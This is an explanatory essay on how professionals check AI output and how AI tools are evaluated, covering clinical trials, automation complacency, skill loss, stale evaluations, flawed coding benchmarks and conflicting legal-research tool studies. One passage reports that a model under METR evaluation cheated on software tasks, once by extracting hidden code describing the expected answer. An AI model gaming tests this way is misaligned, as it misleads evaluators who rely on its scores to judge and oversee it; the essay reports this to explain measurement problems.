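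A randomised trial in the same clinics tested a later version, which checked the notes automatically and marked serious concerns in red. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, had experts review 1,000 of the red alerts, and the experts rated about 92% of the outputs safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice at least partly in 77% of cases, but the experts considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. At most 232 of those 716 unjustified responses were outright refusals, so clinicians more often followed at least some of the advice and still got something wrong, probably by taking only part of it.

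The clinicians' notes in the trial had more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the result was consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician writes, so ignoring good advice may be a mistake in the experts' judgment without affecting most patients.

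In rare cases it may matter a great deal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in the same network who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. The news site iAfrica reported that managers had to coach clinicians and track the alerts they ignored, and that two patients died whose deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had followed the alerts.

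### Staying alert when errors are rare

Errors were frequent in most of these experiments. Dratsch and colleagues, for example, made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. A professional with a good tool might read dozens of correct outputs before she sees a wrong one, and people find it hard to keep looking for errors that rare.

People who monitor a machine that nearly always works check it less often and less carefully, especially when they have other things to do. Psychologists call this automation complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people monitored an automated system while performing other tasks. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when its reliability varied.

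A related finding, the low-prevalence effect, is that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search pictures for a tool among other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Training doesn't remove the tendency to miss things that are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of mammograms into the normal work of a breast screening clinic, where cancer is very rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but only 12% when they read the same images in a batch in which half showed cancer. The difficulty of the images can't explain the difference, and a lack of knowledge is unlikely to. Both experiments used pictures, so the size of the effect may differ for memos or code.

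A calculation shows why rare errors wear a reviewer down. Suppose she reads 1,000 outputs and, like Reader C in the earlier example, flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

| Tool's error rate | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% (two in three) |
| 5% | 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% (three in ten) |
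| 1% | 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% (about one in thirteen) |

Her ability is the same in every row. With the worst tool, two of every three suspicions are right, which rewards her for acting on them. With the best tool, only one in thirteen is right, so from her point of view she is nearly always wrong to be suspicious. Yet if a wrong output costs $10,000 and a $50 check catches 80% of errors, each suspicion is still well worth following up, since a check saves about $600 on average.

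She may respond by raising her threshold for flagging an output. Suppose she raises it until she flags only 1% of right outputs. If she can tell right from wrong exactly as well as before, about three in ten of her flags will now be correct, a higher share than before, but she will catch only about 42% of the wrong outputs.

Fewer errors still reach clients when the tool improves. At an error rate of 1%, 1,000 outputs contain only 10 errors, so even a reviewer who had stopped looking would miss fewer than the 40 she used to miss when the tool erred 20% of the time. The danger is an update that makes the tool worse. Her knowledge of the law carries over to the new version, but she is no longer in the habit of using it. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5% and she keeps her new threshold, she will miss about 29 errors in 1,000 outputs instead of about 6, and nothing in her recent experience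 has prepared her to look for them.

Automatic checkers also raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested AI systems on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs into which they had inserted citation errors. The best result came from GPT-5, which found 84.4% of the errors (its recall). Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right, was 55.0%. If both figures rest on the same counts, only about 41% of its flags were right, and the share would be lower in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer. A lawyer who used it would still have to judge which flags were right.

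### How expertise is kept up and passed on

Experts also have to keep their skills while using the tools. The most often cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen. They looked only at examinations done without the system. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the system was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

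We would expect this drop if the doctors had come to depend on the highlighting. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain it. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations done with AI, which is also below the earlier rate without AI. Since trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

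Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built up over thousands of examinations. They may instead have searched less actively because they had grown used to a prompt. They could probably break that habit faster than they could regain lost knowledge. This system marks spots on a video, whereas a language model writes the whole memo, so the study is weak evidence of how fast a lawyer's reading skills might fade.

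Newer evidence is stronger on how people acquire a skill than on how they lose it. In a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished slightly faster, though the difference could be due to chance, and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill they would need to review an assistant's work.

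Programmers who had the assistant write the code tended to learn little, while those who asked it for explanations or conceptual help learned more. They chose how to use it, however, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The study also tested them right after a short session, so it doesn't show how much either group would know after a year on the job.

Evidence from medical training is thinner. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may accept a model's answer before forming their own list of possible diagnoses, but it relies largely on opinion papers and surveys. The claim that beginners are more easily misled has better support. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions far more often than the veterans, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and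 junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often.

Beginners therefore need practice most, and AI tools are taking over much of the work they used to practice on. Rousse and Scapini worry that the tools will remove the entry-level jobs and apprenticeships where people learn to judge work, yet leave those people responsible for output they couldn't have produced themselves. They compare generative AI to an elevator that takes someone to a high floor without the climb. Their argument is mostly philosophical and draws on a few examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

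A law firm could still have this problem for years without noticing. The partner who rejects the memo built on *Casey* learned the law by reading decisions, long before she had a tool to summarise them. A trainee who has mainly read summaries may use the current tool just as quickly and produce equally polished memos, and the firm would discover the difference only when the tool made a mistake in a memo that nobody senior had time to review.

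## What a formal evaluation establishes and how long it stays true

A professional who knows her subject and uses a tool daily still can't be sure how often it errs, because she mostly learns about the errors she notices. A formal evaluation addresses this by checking every answer in a sample, including those that looked fine. But it takes time, and the vendor may change the tool before anyone reads the result. This problem is clearest in medicine, because researchers there have published thousands of evaluations of language models and others have begun to audit those evaluations.

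### From a question to a published score

Suppose a hospital plans a 200-question test to measure how often an AI assistant gives its doctors wrong answers about drug doses. The times below are assumptions, but they show roughly which steps take the most time.

| Step | Time needed | What the hospital can conclude if it does this well |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the tasks | 17 hours (5 minutes per question) | The result applies to questions its doctors really ask |
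| Fix the version | 1 hour | The result belongs to a known model with known settings |
| Define a correct answer | 67 hours (two pharmacists, 10 minutes each per question) | "Wrong" means the same thing for every answer |
| Collect the outputs | 7 hours by hand, less with software | How much answers vary, if it asks each question several times |
| Grade | 33 hours (two graders, 5 minutes each per answer) | The error rate in this sample |
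| Estimate the uncertainty | 2 hours | The likely error rate on similar questions |
| Publish | Months | Outsiders can check the work and use it |

The work before publication takes about 127 hours, or just over three weeks of one person's time, and more than half of that is spent on the answer key. If the assistant gets 10 of the 200 questions wrong, its measured error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%. This estimate applies to the version and settings tested, on this kind of question.

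Many published evaluations use tasks unlike the work readers care about. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials, which can best show whether a tool helps patients.

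Exam scores are a poor substitute for measuring performance in practice. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks (shared test sets for comparing models). Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the American licensing exam, but 45% to 69% on benchmarks that imitate practice. The size of this gap is hard to interpret because the benchmarks use different scoring methods. HealthBench, for example, grades conversations against criteria written by physicians, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of patients would get a correct answer. The review also cites a clearer comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy was 82% when models read a written case and 62.7% when the information came out in a conversation with the patient.

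A model can also get the right answer without the skill the question is meant to test. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), models often answered questions about medical images correctly after the researchers removed the images. Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* that the choice of data, tasks or metrics can lead to misleading conclusions.

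Researchers often fail to report which version of a model they tested. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* reports that only 27.6% of 246 radiology studies gave the exact version and 35.8% gave the date of access. Some researchers can't find out the exact version. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a test of five chatbots through their public web pages. The team recorded the date and the displayed model name for every question, but not all the platforms showed the exact build.

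A model's performance can change substantially while its name stays the same. *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* includes a retest on four cancer cases, in which GPT-4o's treatment recommendations scored 0.5 on average in August 2024 and 0.88 in August 2025. Four cases are too few to measure the improvement, but someone who cites only "GPT-4o" could mean either result.

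This also affects reviews that combine many studies. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticised a review of language models in mental health care for treating "GPT-4" as a single model. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors’ Reply*, agreed about the problem but pointed out that reviews in health research rarely combine identical treatments. They had grouped the models as closely as the original studies allowed. That defence is reasonable, but readers of the review still can't tell which version an average describes.

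Whether an answer counts as correct depends on what it is for. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* notes that a model may reach the right diagnosis without considering the alternatives. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* notes that simple accuracy measures can miss whether an answer took account of details such as how long the symptoms had lasted. The hospital has to decide before grading whether a correct dose with a wrong explanation counts as an error.

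Researchers also have to decide how often to ask each question. *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson’s disease tasks* used 200 questions and kept one answer per model to each question in its main analysis. It repeated only ten of the questions, which gives a limited idea of how much the scores would change if the test were run again on another day.

### How many answers a comparison needs

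A hospital choosing between two assistants needs a larger test than one that only wants a rough error rate. If the tools' true error rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of graded answers it needs from each is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. Both percentages are conventional choices. For error rates of 5% and 3%, the part in square brackets is 0.0766 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 1,500.

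| Error rates | Graded answers per tool | Errors to expect | Grading time for both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% and 17% | about 110 | 36 and 19 | 37 hours |
| 5% and 3% | about 1,500 | 75 and 45 | 500 hours |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 | 46 and 23 | 770 hours |

The grading times assume ten minutes of expert time per answer, as in the hospital's test. The rates in the top row are for the worst and best legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested.

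Better tools take longer to tell apart because the evidence of a difference comes mainly from their errors. In both the top and bottom rows, one tool errs about twice as often as the other, and the test needs a few dozen errors from each to detect this. Bad tools produce that many in 110 answers, but graders have to read thousands of correct answers to find as many from good tools.

Two pharmacists grading full-time would need just over six weeks to evaluate the tools that err 5% and 3% of the time, which is nearly as long as the median leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

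Giving both tools the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed if the tools tend to fail on the same ones. If the tool with the 2% error rate fails on every question that the better one fails on, about 780 questions are enough instead of 2,300. If their errors are unrelated, using the same questions reduces the number by almost nothing.

Many medical studies are far smaller than this. At least a quarter of the studies Chen and colleagues reviewed had sample sizes below 30. With 30 graded answers per tool, researchers would detect even the difference between 17% and 33% only about three times in ten. *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education* used seven questions and describes its results as exploratory. The two surgeons who graded the answers agreed closely, but a tool that errs 20% of the time has a 21% chance of getting all seven questions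 right.

Harder questions produce more errors, so a test that uses them needs fewer answers to tell good tools apart. In the Parkinson's study, the nine models differed little in factual accuracy, but open-ended tasks separated them better than closed ones. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* similarly notes that near-perfect exam scores are little help in telling which leading model is better. But a hospital that tests only hard questions won't learn how often the tool errs on ordinary ones, which it needs to know to decide how much of the tool's output to check.

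### When the specialists' own tests go wrong

Organisations that specialise in testing AI have more staff and computing power than a hospital, but they have similar problems. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model cheated on some of METR's software tasks, in one case by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

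METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Estimates from the same outputs differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on what counted as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI.

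Programming should be easier to evaluate than medicine or law, because software can run a solution and check whether it works. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests. To build it in 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what the reviewers missed.

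OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem required a function with a particular name that the instructions never mentioned, so working solutions with a different name failed. The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the full set, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

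Other flaws made scores too high. The programming problems came from public websites that AI developers also use for training, and every model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. A rising score could therefore partly reflect better memory of the test.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed only sound tasks could score about 70% at most, so the best models must have passed some broken ones. Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete solutions.

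OpenAI sells some of the models that these benchmarks rank, so it isn't a neutral auditor. But its examples are specific enough for others to check, and the flaws affect its competitors' scores too. A hospital's answer key for 200 questions, reviewed by two pharmacists, probably also contains mistakes. If those mistakes cause 2% of correct answers to be marked wrong, a tool with a true error rate of 3% will appear to err about 5% of the time.

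### How old a result is when it appears

Publication adds a delay after testing. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 publications and found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old at publication. In most of them, a newer generation had already replaced at least one of the tested model families. The researchers chose the 40 publications deliberately, so the figures may not hold for the whole field. The nine months include any time between a model's release and the test, as well as the wait for publication.

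Part of the lag exists before anyone submits a paper. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models evaluated in 18,574 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart.

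The size of this gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of the test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers they examined in full text gave one. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was only 3.52 points. Authors who are careful to report dates may also choose newer models, which would explain some of the difference. The median was still behind the best available model in both groups. A professional whose firm uses a cheaper or older model may find such papers more relevant than papers about the best one.

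Eventually the vendor retires the model, and nobody can repeat the test. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 uses of a specific model in 5,242 biomedical papers. In 2.9% of these uses, the model had already been retired when the paper came out, and in 42% it had been retired or was due to be within two years. Where a retirement date was known, the median time left at publication was 538 days. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 months after releasing it, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement.

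Retirement dates probably understate the problem, because a product can change while keeping the same name. Readers may also not notice how narrow or old the evidence is. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor can then come away believing that AI can't diagnose, when the study found only that GPT-4o mini failed at a diagnostic task without web search.

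Peer-reviewed studies are slow to publish, but Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA quoted in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), argues for them because the only other checks on AI development are inside the companies. A vendor can test its new version before release and publish the score the same day, but customers then have to trust the vendor's choice of tasks and grading.

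### What lasts longer than a score

A score describes one version of a system, and a ranking can change even sooner because one new competitor can overturn it. But *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* argues that a study's age alone doesn't show whether it is still useful. A 500-day-old study may still be the best account of what a system did at the time, while a 20-day-old benchmark result may mislead if the researchers didn't report the software around the model. The paper recommends updating only the claims that depend on the newest models.

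Types of failure may last longer, especially when many models share them. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on medical questions, including 512 for which the accepted answer had changed. All eight tended to rely on outdated knowledge. Any model trained on years of medical writing will have been trained on much superseded advice, so a doctor has more reason to expect this weakness in a ninth model than a mistake that only one of the eight made. A tool that searches current guidelines may have this problem less often. Some failures do become rarer. In legal research tools, for example, invented cases gave way to real cases described incorrectly.

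Test methods often outlast the models too. Researchers can test any new model by removing the image from a question and checking whether the model still answers it. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses of AI into five clinician-validated categories, such as writing notes and communicating with patients. New models won't make those categories obsolete, since doctors will still write notes. The definition of hallucination that Magesh and colleagues used also applies to any tool that cites sources.

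An evaluation's questions don't last as long as its methods. SWE-bench Verified was published in August 2024, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after 18 months. Answer keys go out of date when the facts change, even if nobody leaks them. A hospital that wrote its key before a dosing guideline changed would mark answers that follow the new guideline wrong and answers that follow the old one right.

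### Whether faster tests can keep up

Software that grades answers could shorten this delay considerably. The hospital could then rerun its 200 questions overnight after every update. Even without automatic grading, a second round would take about 43 hours instead of 127, because the hospital could reuse the questions and answer key from the first.

Automatic graders also make mistakes. The tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working code, and GPT-5 raised many false alarms when Liu and colleagues had it look for citation errors. In the audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents supervised by a researcher marked 200 tasks as broken, while human engineers marked 249. The two groups differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

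Suppose an automatic grader catches 90% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. Two tools with true error rates of 5% and 3% would then appear to have error rates of 9.25% and 7.55%. The hospital would need about 4,200 answers per tool to tell them apart, instead of 1,500, though the increase hardly matters if software does the grading.

Grading errors matter much more if the grader treats the tools differently. If it rejects 8% of the better tool's right answers, perhaps because of their style, that tool will appear to be wrong 10.5% of the time and rank below the worse one. Grading more answers would only make the hospital more confident in the wrong ranking.

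People can correct much of this by reading only the answers that the software flags. In the example with equal false alarms, the hospital would collect about 1,700 answers per tool, and its pharmacists would read about 285 flagged ones in total, which would take 48 hours instead of 500. The pharmacists would remove the false alarms but would never see the wrong answers that the software had passed. OpenAI's engineers likewise reviewed only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so there may be more broken tasks among the other 445. A hospital should therefore also read a random sample of the answers that passed.

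Continuous testing can also show when a tool changes. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* followed several AI services over time, using an automatic grader adjusted to match human judgements. The researchers could tell that one model had got worse, and when, but not why, because the providers don't publish what they change. Knowing the date would still help a hospital, which could ask its doctors to check more answers while it investigated. But a hospital that tested once a month at the usual 5% significance level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changed.

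An evaluation could also help doctors judge individual answers by measuring whether a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Doctors would then know whether a tool's "I am not sure" is a good reason to check its answer. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites a review by Bedi and colleagues, which found that only 1.2% of 519 studies in health care made this comparison.

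## Why comparisons of the same tools disagree

Suppose the lawyer in Ohio looks for another estimate of the accuracy of her research tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The study her firm relied on found that 42% of the tool's answers were accurate. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, puts the figure at about 90%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Another test, which did not include Westlaw, scored four other AI products between 74% and 78% on legal research, all higher than human lawyers.

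The figures alone don't show that one of these sources is wrong or that legal AI improved enormously between the tests, because they come from different products, questions and definitions of a good answer. Outsiders can trace many of the differences, since two of the three tests came with published methods and the companies that sell the tools replied in public.

### Two tests of legal research tools

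Magesh and colleagues wrote down and registered 202 questions before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions based on which ones produced errors. They tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research between 23 and 27 May. They graded the answers by hand and published the results in a journal in April 2025.

An answer counted as accurate if it was correct and cited valid sources for its main statements. Refusals, irrelevant replies and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or a false claim about a source.

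| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% |

These figures are slightly imprecise. The paper also gives Westlaw's accuracy as 41%. A recheck raised Ask Practical Law AI's accuracy from 19% to 20%, which partly explains why that tool's row doesn't add up to 100%.

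The later test, *VLAIR* (2025), comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers, one of which the company later dropped because it named the wrong jurisdiction. In the first three weeks of July 2025, Vals AI collected answers from three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and from ChatGPT. Lawyers at an American firm answered the same questions using any research tool except generative AI. The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%.

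The two tests had no product in common. The closest match is between two OpenAI systems, but Magesh and colleagues tested GPT-4 without access to any documents, while Vals AI tested ChatGPT Team, which searches the web by default. The results therefore can't contradict each other about any particular tool. To compare them as measurements of "legal AI" in general, a reader would have to know how much of the difference comes from the tools and how much from the tests.

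### Different versions, questions and prompts

More than a year passed between the two rounds of testing, and language models improved a great deal in that time. Newer models probably explain part of the better results, but nobody can say how much, because no product answered both sets of questions.

The questions also served different purposes. Of the 202 that Magesh and colleagues used, 80 covered general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam. Another 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers made the set hard on purpose to test vendors' claim that retrieval had solved hallucination. They warn that their rates don't estimate how often the tools err across all the questions lawyers ask. The firms that helped Vals AI supplied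 questions typical of everyday private practice.

Trick questions don't seem to explain the bad results, though Thomson Reuters complained that tests should use realistic questions. The tools were most accurate on the questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case that makes it theft to absorb sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels, and did worse on the categories closest to lawyers' real work. The grading slightly raised accuracy on the false-premise questions, because a refusal that mentioned finding no pertinent sources counted as correct only on those questions.

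The mix of questions can still change a score. In the test by Vals AI, 14 questions required the law of more than one jurisdiction, and participants scored an average of 14 points lower on them. These questions made up 7% of the test, so they lowered the overall score by about 1 point. If they had made up 35%, the share of questions about jurisdiction or recent changes in the older study, they would have lowered it by about 5 points. This is only a rough estimate, because the two categories aren't the same. The extra 4 points would be small compared with the gap between 42% and 90%, but as large as the difference between the highest and lowest scores of the four AI products.

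Vals AI also gave the tools more help. It included in each question an instruction on where to look, such as "Search California primary law", because some products let users filter by jurisdiction. It acknowledges that this may not have fully tested the products' ability to find sources. The lawyer in Ohio often has to work out which court's law applies, and a tool that does well with the instruction may do worse without it. Vals AI asked each product each question at least three times to reduce random variation. Magesh and colleagues pasted each question into a new conversation.

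Neither test allowed follow-up questions, though a lawyer who gets a vague answer would normally ask one. This could make the tools look worse than they are in practice. It could also make them look better, since a long conversation gives a tool more chances to make mistakes.

### The same answer under two marking schemes

The tests probably differ most in how they treat an answer that is mostly right. Magesh and colleagues put each answer in one category and count it as a hallucination if it contains even one false statement. Vals AI awards points, with accuracy making up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and format 10%. An answer that reaches the right conclusion but contains a minor error gets two of the three points for accuracy.

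The table applies both schemes to six imaginary answers. All except the refusal are clearly written and get full marks for format.

| Answer | Vals AI | Magesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the right sources | 100% | Accurate |
| Right conclusion and sources, one minor factual error | 83% | Hallucinated |
| Correct, but one citation for a key point doesn't support it | 73% | Hallucinated |
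| Correct, with no citations | 60% | Incomplete |
| Wrong conclusion, but the right sources | 50% | Hallucinated |
| No answer | 0% | Incomplete |

A tool that made one minor factual error in every answer could score 83% in the newer test, higher than any product tested. In the older test, the same tool would have a hallucination rate of 100%. So although the products scored 74% to 78%, the share of their answers with at least one error could be much higher than a quarter, or somewhat lower.

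Which scheme is better depends on what a lawyer wants to know. Points are more informative about how much work an answer saves, because she can correct a minor error in a useful memo. If she wants to know how many answers she must correct before filing, she needs the share that contain any error.

Vendors have their own preferences about how to count errors. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), who runs product management for Westlaw, objects to counting every flawed answer alike. He distinguishes correct answers with a bad reference, correct answers that contain a false statement, and answers that are wrong throughout. He considers only the last kind a serious risk and says it is rare in the company's testing. He argues that bad references do little harm because researchers notice them when they read the cited law.

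This assumes that researchers read the cited passages. A bad reference can mislead a lawyer who only checks that the case exists, while one who reads every cited passage loses a few minutes. The harm depends on the user's habits, so a vendor can't rank errors by harm for all of its customers.

Magesh and colleagues found that even executives at the same company, Thomson Reuters, used the word "hallucination" differently. One seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another defined it as any plausible response that is completely false. Dahn prefers the word "errors", because a real case that is wrong for the question can worry customers as much as an invented one.

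### One set of answers, several rankings

Two reports can even rank the same products differently using the same answers. By the share of questions that led to a hallucination, Ask Practical Law AI ties with Lexis+ AI for the best result in the 2024 test, with 17% each. But it gave a complete answer to only 38% of the questions. If we divide by complete answers instead of questions, the rates become

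- 17 / (100 − 18) = 21% for Lexis+ AI,
- 33 / (100 − 25) = 44% for Westlaw,
- 17 / (100 − 62) = 45% for Ask Practical Law AI.

Ask Practical Law AI drops from joint first to joint last with Westlaw. Competing vendors could truthfully claim either that it hallucinates half as often as Westlaw or that its answers are no more reliable than Westlaw's.

The second calculation has a weakness, because "incomplete" includes correct answers without citations as well as refusals, and a user would regard an uncited answer as an answer. The share of Ask Practical Law AI's answers that were hallucinated is therefore between 17%, if all the incomplete replies were uncited answers, and 45%, if all were refusals. The tool mostly refused to answer on the questions with a false premise, at least.

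Results also depend on whether a refusal counts as a failure. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who oversees the product, explains that the company designed it to decline questions its own guidance material doesn't cover, including many of those in the study. Such refusals are intended, and they are safe for the user. But a lawyer who pays for a research tool and gets no answer to three questions in five still has to research those questions herself.

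A firm can settle this by deciding how bad a missing answer is compared with a wrong one. If a missing answer is r times as bad, the loss per 100 questions is 33 + 25r for Westlaw and 17 + 62r for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI is therefore the better of the two when r is below about 0.43, and Westlaw is better when r is above that. Lexis+ AI beats both at any value of r, so the choice of measure affects only the order of the other two.

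Answer length also affects the comparison. The average Westlaw answer had 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a longer answer has more room for a false statement. Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate was 21% and Westlaw's was 44%. If errors were spread evenly through the text and Westlaw made them at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 31% of 350-word answers would contain one. Length would then explain a little less than half the gap. This estimate is rough because real answers vary in length and errors cluster, but a vendor could still lower its tool's hallucination rate just by making the answers shorter.

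Refusals mattered much less in the newer test because there were fewer of them. Vals AI reports that Midpage failed to respond to three questions for technical reasons and couldn't find the right documents for eight more, which was the most of any product. Products sometimes earned partial credit for explaining why they couldn't answer. ChatGPT, for example, responded to a question about campaign contribution limits by suggesting official places to look. The evaluators gave it half a point on average, and Vals AI admits it doesn't know why.

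### Graders and the human comparison

Graders also judge the same answers differently. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person regrade 48 answers without seeing the first grades, and the two gradings agreed on 85.4% of them. That is good agreement for legal questions, but about one answer in seven was still put in a different category. Such disagreements may partly cancel out in an average, but not if one group of graders is consistently stricter than another.

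Vals AI hid which product had written each answer and had at least two lawyers or law librarians grade it. The graders compared each answer with the law firm's model answer, so what the model answer included could decide the result. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations or trade associations. The model answer included several exceptions to the general rule. The lawyers who answered it gave the definition in the statute and one court ruling and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%.

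The lawyers, however, outscored the AI products on a question that used the terms "sponsor" and "broker" without saying that it concerned the sale of securities. The lawyers understood this from the context and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered as if the question were about real estate.

Vals AI acknowledges that the lawyers may have lost points because they wrote shorter answers. The lawyers also received fewer zeros than the AI products. If the test had counted only complete failures, the lawyers might have ranked first with the same answers and graders.

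The lawyers' 69% also depends on who they were and the conditions they worked under. They had two weeks for the whole set of questions and took about 23 minutes per question on average, according to LawSites, a news site on legal technology. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that they apparently had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back. Lawyers working for a real client usually have both. The comparison with lawyers is still useful. Magesh and colleagues had no lawyers answer their questions, so their study can't show whether a junior associate would have made fewer mistakes than Westlaw's tool.

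The report's figures on how far the AI products beat the lawyers don't fit together. The AI products reportedly did better on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and where the lawyers did better, their average margin was 9 points. These margins would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but their reported lead was between 5 and 9 points. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently from the overall scores. Until that is clear, the overall scores are safer to quote.

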